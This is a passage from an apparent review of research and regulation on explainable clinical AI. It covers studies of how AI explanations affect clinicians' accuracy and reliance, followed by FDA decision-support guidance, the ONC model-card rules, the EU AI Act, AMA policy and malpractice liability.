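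In many treatment decisions, clinicians can also accept part of the advice and not the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians make treatment decisions for real sepsis cases taken from hospital records, with an AI that recommended doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For decisions like these, the four outcomes have to be considered for each part of the advice separately.

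Both studies came before LLMs were widely used to explain medical advice. Later experiments compare written explanations with heat maps, include people with different levels of training, and measure whether clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy.

### Reasons written by an LLM

The largest comparison of explanation types is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026 under a different title. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures from the published version. The study had two parts, one with the public and one with primary care physicians. In both, chance decided which of four displays a participant saw with each AI diagnosis:

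- the diagnosis and the model's confidence
- a heat map as well
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from an LLM, GPT-4V

In the first part, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs of moles as harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. It raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether its diagnosis was right. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

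| | Diagnosis only | Heat map | Similar images | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

As in the invented sepsis example, the LLM explanation gave the best overall result but lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, adding the explanation would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was right about more than roughly 58% of images.

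In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The LLM was given this diagnosis and justified it by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other. This explanation was plausible, because the mole was somewhat uneven and uneven shape is a recognised sign of melanoma, but it supported the wrong diagnosis. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without training found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

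In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They also saw 12 images each, but had to type in up to three possible diagnoses from among hundreds of skin diseases. The AI diagnosed an average of 9.5 of the 12 images correctly. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with an LLM explanation raised it by 17.7. Adding the explanation therefore appears to have reduced the improvement by 8.1 points, but the margin of error runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

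Wrong AI diagnoses hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors because of their expertise. The accuracy scores may not show this, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. The mammogram readers began at about 80%, so wrong suggestions could lower their accuracy much more.

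A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives the conclusion some support. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues also found more "deferential" participants among the students, meaning people who gave no correct answer when the AI was wrong. But people can also meet this definition because the images are hard. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would, if shown two such images, get both wrong 78% of the time and be counted as deferential.

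The LLM explanations had a clearer effect on physicians' confidence. Xu and colleagues calculated how closely confidence followed accuracy, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), and found 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with LLM explanations. Physicians who read the explanations had a better idea of when they were likely to be right, even though they were not right more often than physicians who saw only the diagnosis. That could help on a ward, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order a test. When the AI was wrong, however, LLM explanations made the public's confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

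### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a better result for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

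| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last row does not support this when the reasoning is compared with the standard answer, because radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with either. They did benefit from the reasoning by following more of the right ones, without the increase in overreliance that Xu and colleagues found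 among the public.

Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave the standard answer. That extra case equals five percentage points, so it could account for a good part of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. The step-by-step group was still ahead after the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

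Radiologists also followed 94% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning was incorrect, and 91% when it was sound. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, flawed reasoning would probably have made some of them reject it. They may have recognised the correct diagnoses without relying on the reasoning.

The list of five did badly, although it resembles how doctors consider alternatives. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and tumours in her liver and spine. The step-by-step answer correctly suggested a melanoma that had started in the eye, but the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and omitted melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others, much as one of the Bristol doctors had feared.

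These percentages measure agreement, since the radiologists gave no diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's. Some who agreed with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake on their own. The wrong diagnoses also came from different cases in each group, four with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list, so harder cases could explain part of the difference between 30% and 63–80%.

### Marks on a scan

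The strongest evidence for explanations comes from images on which the software marks its findings. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Because the same people read the same scans each time, differences in skill between groups could not affect the result.

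The Lancet Digital Health published this trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the published version. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers. The AI's advice was correct 80% of the time. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At those odds, a reader who diagnoses 80 of 100 scans correctly without AI would diagnose about 88 correctly. Readers' confidence also rose, but their reading time did not fall significantly.

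The figure of 1.84 compares correct AI advice with annotations to no AI, so it leaves out wrong advice and does not isolate the effect of the annotations. The more relevant result is that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. Readers who had doubted a correct prediction could look at the marked spot and see the blood.

Gaube and colleagues also conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This result depends partly on the study's design. If 40 of the 50 predictions were right and ten were wrong, readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. Still, *Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar finding from simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six areas of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart tracings. Participants gave their own judgement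 before seeing the AI's. AI advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a more common problem than accepting bad advice.

Marks on an image can apparently also help radiologists reject false alarms. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either an AI score alone or a score and a heat map. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of diseased images correctly identified and the share of clear images correctly identified, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the heat map's benefit must have come from the clear X-rays. If that detection rate is the one used in the average, radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of those X-rays with the score alone and 77% with the heat map.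 A likely reason is that radiologists could check the brightest areas of the map and see that there was no lesion.

Clinicians can verify less in some other images. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on typical example images reduced it to 14.3 days, but that further drop could be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations.

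### Acceptance, trust and confidence

Experiments that measure only acceptance tend to favour explanations. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three displays on 63 clinicians: the AI's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both the chart and an interpretation in clinical language. Each clinician saw all three, and the order varied. The researchers measured acceptance as weight of advice, which is normally calculated as

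weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor first estimates a risk at 20%, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means she adopted it.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, 11 senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
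| Weight of advice, 9 fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, 43 residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order. The senior doctors' acceptance more than doubled, so their experience did not keep a well-written interpretation from influencing them. The effect was weaker among the fellows and among clinicians in surgical departments, where the differences in acceptance could be due to chance.

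The study is good evidence that a few sentences in clinical language persuade doctors more than a chart of SHAP values. But weight of advice doesn't measure whether doctors were right to be persuaded. A doctor who raises a risk estimate from 20% to 40% after seeing the advice gets the same score whether the patient's true risk is 60% or 5%. An explanation that made doctors more likely to accept wrong estimates would therefore score as well as one that helped them recognise right ones, and a hospital that used this measure to choose a display might select the most persuasive one rather than the one that best helped doctors judge the advice.

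Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their own diagnoses and in the system when it gave written reasons and showed the relevant areas of the image than when they used conventional AI. Xu and colleagues cite this study as finding no significant difference in accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues' sonographers became more confident with explanations, but neither their trust in the AI nor their reliance on it changed. So researchers cannot substitute one of these measures for another. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found three studies of explanations for data such as test results. All three reported more trust, and the researchers behind two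 of them warned that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much or too little.

### Learning from what happens to patients

If an explanation doesn't expose wrong advice, clinicians might still learn to recognize it from experience with the system. Rahman and colleagues interviewed Australian intensive care staff, most of whom expected to judge a system by its record over time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such a record.

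In one experiment, physicians recruited online were told to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, half labeled as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels supposedly came from an AI and included no explanation. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

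In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
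|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. Their own treatment choices may have made it harder to see that the labels were wrong. With the useless drug, an average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the other 30. At a recovery rate of 70%, she would have seen about 16 successes in the first group and eight in the second. The label appeared to be right because she had treated twice as many patients in the first group. To discover that the drug did nothing, she would have had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the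 "low sensitivity" patients rated the drug as more effective for that group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a label was not obviously irrational. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that an AI label is especially misleading. But the conditions for learning were unusually favourable, because each physician saw a clear result immediately after every decision. A doctor who gives antibiotics for a doubtful sepsis alert may never find out whether the patient had sepsis, since the alert will look correct if the patient recovers.

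This is also a reason to be less reassured by Rahman and colleagues' prediction that clinicians will need explanations less as they get used to a tool. Clinicians could ask for fewer explanations as a tool becomes familiar, even if they have learned nothing about when it fails.

### Why the results differ

Expertise probably explains some of the variation. A dermatologist can compare "irregular border" with hundreds of moles she has seen, whereas most patients have to take the phrase on trust. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of Xu and colleagues' study from the lead author's department, is more cautious than the paper. It reports that the explanations' influence fades sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. The experienced mammogram readers still lost more than a third of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise also has to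 match the task. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had more than ten years of experience on average, but none with the disease they were asked about, which was fictitious.

The results also depend on how hard the task is and how accurate the AI is. If clinicians are usually wrong and the AI is usually right, as with Xu and colleagues' physicians, almost anything that makes them follow it more will improve their accuracy. If clinicians are already accurate, following the AI more can improve their accuracy only a little and could reduce it a lot. So a hospital cannot assume that a result from an experiment in which 80% of the advice was right will hold for a sepsis alert that is right one time in four.

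The type of explanation matters, but no type is consistently the most helpful. Written reasons from GPT-4 helped radiologists in one study but were the least helpful of four displays for primary care physicians in another. Heat maps helped with lung lesions but did little to offset the effect of the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study. It is more useful to distinguish explanations by whether they contain something the clinician can check against the patient.

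A clinician can check a mark on a CT scan by looking for blood at that spot. Hanne and her colleagues could check the graph for the infants' videos in Norway by replaying the seconds when the risk rose. A doctor can check only part of a SHAP chart, confirming that the lactate level is correct but not that it deserves 13 points. A general sentence such as "the presentation is consistent with infection" gives the doctor nothing useful to check, because it would fit most patients who have a fever, with or without an infection.

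*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which the explanations could not help physicians tell good advice from bad. The researchers gave physicians both safe and deliberately dangerous treatment recommendations, but for any one patient the explanation was the same in both cases. They list this as an unintended weakness of the experiment. Explanations of real systems can have the same weakness. For example, a list of a patient's abnormal results might fit a small dose of a drug as well as a large one, in which case a clinician could not use it to tell which dose was right.

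Checking an explanation helps a clinician judge the advice only if the findings it cites bear on whether the advice is right. The doctor on the surgical ward can confirm the woman's fever and fast pulse, but the operation could explain both. Falling blood pressure or pus in the wound would be much stronger evidence of infection, because both are far more likely if she is infected than if she is not. None of the experiments sorted explanations this way, so this account of why their results differ is an interpretation that has yet to be tested.

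It may also matter whether clinicians judge the case before or after seeing the AI's answer. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that an explanation can lead people to look for evidence that fits the AI's answer, and that judging the case first can reduce this. Xu and colleagues tested both orders and found no significant difference in physicians' final accuracy. Among physicians given LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, but each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early but did little once doctors had formed a view.

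### What experiments with written cases cannot show

In all of these experiments, the clinicians knew that their decisions would not harm any patient. Most saw an image or a few lines of text, with no patient to examine or relatives to ask. The experiments could therefore overstate how useful explanations are, because a doctor with nothing else to go on may read them more closely. They could also overstate how readily clinicians accept bad advice, since a doctor who doubted an alert on a ward could examine the patient again.

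Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what is on the screen, but clinicians on a busy ward may not have time to open an explanation, and it can't help them if they don't, however well it worked in a study. Most of the experiments also lasted for only one or a few sessions, so they cannot show what happens after a doctor has seen a thousand alerts.

Studies also often include few wrong recommendations. Xu and colleagues' 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong diagnoses in total, or roughly 95 for each type of explanation. That can reveal a large effect on overreliance but could easily miss a moderate one. Researchers usually choose or create the errors themselves, but a model's real mistakes may be subtler or may occur mainly in patients whom doctors also find difficult.

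A count of correct answers gives every mistake the same weight. In the brain scan study, missing a haemorrhage and reporting one that isn't there each lowered the score by one point, although the first could kill the patient and the second might lead to another scan. An explanation could therefore improve accuracy and still harm patients if it prevented many minor errors and caused a few serious ones.

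None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. The randomised trial in Cleveland did, but it compared a sepsis alert and a pharmacist with usual care, and did not test whether an explanation made the alert more useful. To test that, researchers would have to run the same model for everyone and randomise which clinicians see its reasons. If explanations reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 15% to 14%, researchers would need about 39,000 of these patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised whole wards.

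## What must be disclosed, and who answers for the decision?

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation helps to determine whether the government regulates the software at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and software can count as one. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of that category. To qualify, software must meet four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act:

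1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, not patients, with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

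Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. An image classifier that reads the woman's chest X-ray fails the first, even if it explains its output well. A literature assistant that matches her details to published studies can meet all four, provided the doctor can see the basis for its advice.

The fourth criterion helps determine whether FDA regulates software as a device, but it does not give clinicians a right to an explanation. A developer who wants to keep the basis of a recommendation private can sell the software as a device and follow FDA's device rules. A doctor who gets only a percentage from such a product cannot use section 520 to demand the reasons.

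### What FDA recommends disclosing

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It recommends six kinds of disclosure for software intended to meet the fourth criterion. In the example here, the woman with the new hip has recovered, a scan has shown thin bones, and a program suggests a drug to prevent fractures. The right-hand column uses invented details to show what each disclosure would give a doctor.

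| What FDA recommends disclosing | What the doctor might learn |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | The program is for doctors treating adults over 50, and not for urgent decisions |
| Required inputs | It needs her age, earlier fractures and a bone scan from the past two years |
| General method | A statistical model estimates her fracture risk, and a named edition of a guideline links the risk to a treatment |
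| Data behind the method | The developers used 40,000 patients from 12 hospitals, few of them over 85 |
| Validation results | The risk estimates were accurate in patients from other hospitals, but less so in people with kidney disease |
| Knowns and unknowns about this patient | Her record contains no recent kidney test |

The list covers most of what clinicians asked for in interviews. The named guideline lets the doctor find the evidence for the action, the data and validation results are evidence for the system, and the last item adds to the clinical basis. FDA also advises developers to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching her results to a guideline's criteria. It wants all of this in plain language, even if the software is proprietary, with the most important information first so that the doctor isn't overloaded.

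In two of FDA's examples, the software discloses a good deal but not enough, and FDA classes it as a device. The first program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers say they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and they summarise its performance. But the doctor cannot see which information it takes from the record, whether the developers validated it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The second program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It identifies its inputs but does not provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient.

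In a similar example, a program that ranks cancer drugs passes. It supplies the full study reports with a brief summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and adds the warnings from the drugs' labels. If Watson for Oncology had done the same, a doctor would at least have had the warning about bleeding in front of her when it recommended bevacizumab for the man with lung cancer.

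The guidance is a limited standard for explanations. It is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways. FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can understand what the software shows them, but it does not ask them to test whether an explanation reflects how the software produced its recommendation. An LLM's fluent rationale could therefore help a product look reviewable even if the model reached its answer another way. Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so FDA does not examine it before it goes on sale.

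### Why urgent alerts fail the test

FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also says automation bias increases when people must act urgently. One example is software that analyses patient information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. The sepsis message about the woman with the new hip comes from this kind of software, so the software is a device function under the guidance, even if the message lists every fact behind it.

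This is close to the argument that proof of performance can replace an explanation. If the doctor has no time to check the software's reasoning, FDA oversight has to provide some of the assurance that her own review would have. But she still has to decide whether to follow the alert, and she can't infer from the software's classification as a device how often it is right on her ward.

A small change in how urgent the use is can determine whether FDA regulates a program. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program can also recommend a specific antibiotic, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, without FDA enforcing the rules against it.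 So a program that suggests an antibiotic may go unregulated, while one that warns of a high risk of sepsis is regulated. The Australian intensive care doctor had the opposite preference, and would let a system rank patients but not choose a drug.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA's treatment of the antibiotic program is one of the main changes from the 2022 guidance, which had drawn criticism. FDA still interprets the third criterion as excluding software that issues one specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a more relaxed interpretation that permits single recommendations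 more explicitly. The change may also keep developers from adding poor options just to offer several. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, a list of five did little for the radiologists.

The other main change concerns urgency. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. According to the National Law Review, FDA removed most of that language in January 2026 and made urgency a consideration under the fourth criterion, but left at least one reference under the third, perhaps by oversight. The correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages. The examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so such software still fails, but it is not entirely clear which criterion it fails.

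### The short life of the federal "model card"

A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, covered predictive tools whether or not they were devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record systems, finalised it in late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The rule required developers to disclose 31 "source attributes", standard items of information about how they had built, validated and maintained a tool. People often called the resulting disclosure a model card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label in a letter to the government.

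HTI-1 defined a predictive tool as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This definition includes both simple logistic regression and large language models. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the attributes were meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and effective. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

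The rule reached many hospitals but left gaps. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that it applied when a developer supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified record system, so it did not cover every tool that a hospital bought elsewhere. The source attributes also described the tool rather than the patient, so the woman's doctor could have learned from them who was in the training data, but not which of her results had triggered the alert. And the regulation let hospitals limit access to certain users, so the information was most useful to the staff who chose and configured the software.

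On 29 December 2025, when the requirement had been in force for almost a year, ONC proposed to remove it in a rule called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC's reasons included that model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

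Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source attribute ("model card") requirements and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. It also removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

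ONC had a point about clinical utility. No study described here shows that source attributes improved a clinician's decision, and the Dutch clinicians whom Mingels interviewed found parts of a similar checklist overwhelming. But a year was very little time to demonstrate a benefit, and bedside decisions were probably the wrong place to look for one. Even if no doctor on the ward reads the information, it could protect patients by letting a hospital check, before buying a sepsis model, whether antibiotics are among its inputs or whether its developers counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted.

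Hospitals can still ask for these details when they negotiate a contract, and Legal 500 expects contracts and market pressure to replace many of the certification requirements. This may work for a large hospital system, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who can interpret the answers. Developers may also still have duties under existing contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination laws, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

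### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act addresses the question at the level of the hospital. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that counts as a medical device and requires assessment by an outside body before sale. A sepsis alert would normally fall into this group, because European device law requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions.

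Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and information about the data used to build it. They must describe any technical means the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply with good test results and clear instructions, without explaining each prediction.

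Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to resist it. Doctors could have every power that Article 14 describes and still follow most of the wrong alerts.

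Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In medicine, this right belongs to the patient, not the clinician. It also covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. A patient whom software had put at the back of the queue in an emergency department might be able to use Article 86, but the woman on the surgical ward probably could not.

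The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these high-risk requirements, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these requirements would not apply to them directly, so the rules for a sepsis alert could change again.

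### What professional bodies ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, asks for more than any of these laws. In June 2025 its House of Delegates adopted a policy that "explainable AI with safety and efficacy data" should be the expected form of AI for clinical use. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and even these need safety and efficacy data before a regulator approves them or a hospital adopts them. AMA's *Reference Committee E* (2026) reproduces the policy, which makes three further demands:

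- A qualified human must be able to interpret an explanation and act on it, and independent third parties, not the developer, should judge whether it meets this standard.
- Developers should not use explainability as a substitute for other proof of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.
- Concerns about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for an explanation.

The AMA therefore wants both proof and explanation, and takes neither side in the dispute over them. Its science council justified the demand for explanation by arguing that an unexplained output removes the clinician's training and expertise from the decision, according to Healthcare News' *AMA Adopts Policy Aimed at Ensuring Transparency in AI Tools*. This is too strong as a general claim, because a doctor who receives a bare sepsis alert can still examine the patient and use what she knows about sepsis. But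 she can't check the reasoning behind the alert for flaws if she can't see it.

Independent assessment is probably the most useful part of the policy, because developers have an interest in calling their products explainable. The policy would be stronger if assessors also had to test whether the explanations accurately reflect how a product reaches its recommendations.

In June 2026 the AMA considered its science council's review of how AI tools could show doctors the quality of the medical evidence behind recommendations. The council said graded evidence could increase confidence in AI, but it also acknowledged research in which explanations increased reliance on AI even when the AI was wrong. In its draft, the council asked the AMA to promote transparency so that tools clearly showed the quality, grading and sources of evidence, and doctors could verify the recommendations.

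The delegates adopted a weaker version. Under it, doctors should have enough information to make sound decisions, which "depending on the tool, may include" the grading of evidence and its sources (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The qualification allows for differences between tools. A literature assistant that recommends antibiotics can display the certainty of the studies it cites, but a model that only predicts sepsis has no treatment studies to grade, so the doctor needs validation results instead. Still, a developer whose product does recommend treatments could use "may" to justify leaving the grades out.

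The AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and evaluating evidence. These policies direct the AMA's lobbying but do not bind developers, so their effect depends on whether regulators or hospitals adopt them.

In another policy, the AMA asks for a note in the medical record whenever AI directly affects a patient's care. The panel in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* rejected a similar proposal. A note would help later doctors avoid counting an AI suggestion and the diagnosis based on it as two separate opinions. It could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

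The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the authorities that license and discipline US doctors. Its 2024 statement, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds the doctor responsible. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a rationale. Following the recommendation without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who uses AI but departs from its advice should document why.

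The statement gives clinicians a practical reason to ask for the clinical basis for a recommendation, since "the computer recommended it" is not a rationale. But a doctor can give a rationale without knowing how the software works. The woman's doctor could write that she gave antibiotics because of a fever, falling blood pressure and pus in the wound, which would justify the treatment whether or not the alert had used any of these findings.

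### When a patient sues the doctor

A patient who sues a US doctor for malpractice generally must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done. AI does not change this test, but it adds advice that the doctor either followed or rejected.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines when doctors could be liable for following or rejecting an AI's advice. A doctor who gives standard treatment is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended something better. A doctor who departs from standard treatment on an AI's advice risks liability if the advice was wrong and the patient is harmed. On this analysis, the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which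 wastes much of its potential benefit. That incentive would change if courts came to see following certain AI systems as part of standard care.

There is little case law on this. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, searched for US court decisions about injuries involving software and analysed 51, some from outside health care. Few involved the kind of AI discussed here. Cases about older software can suggest how a court might reason, but they do not settle what a doctor should do when a learned model's recommendation comes without an explanation.

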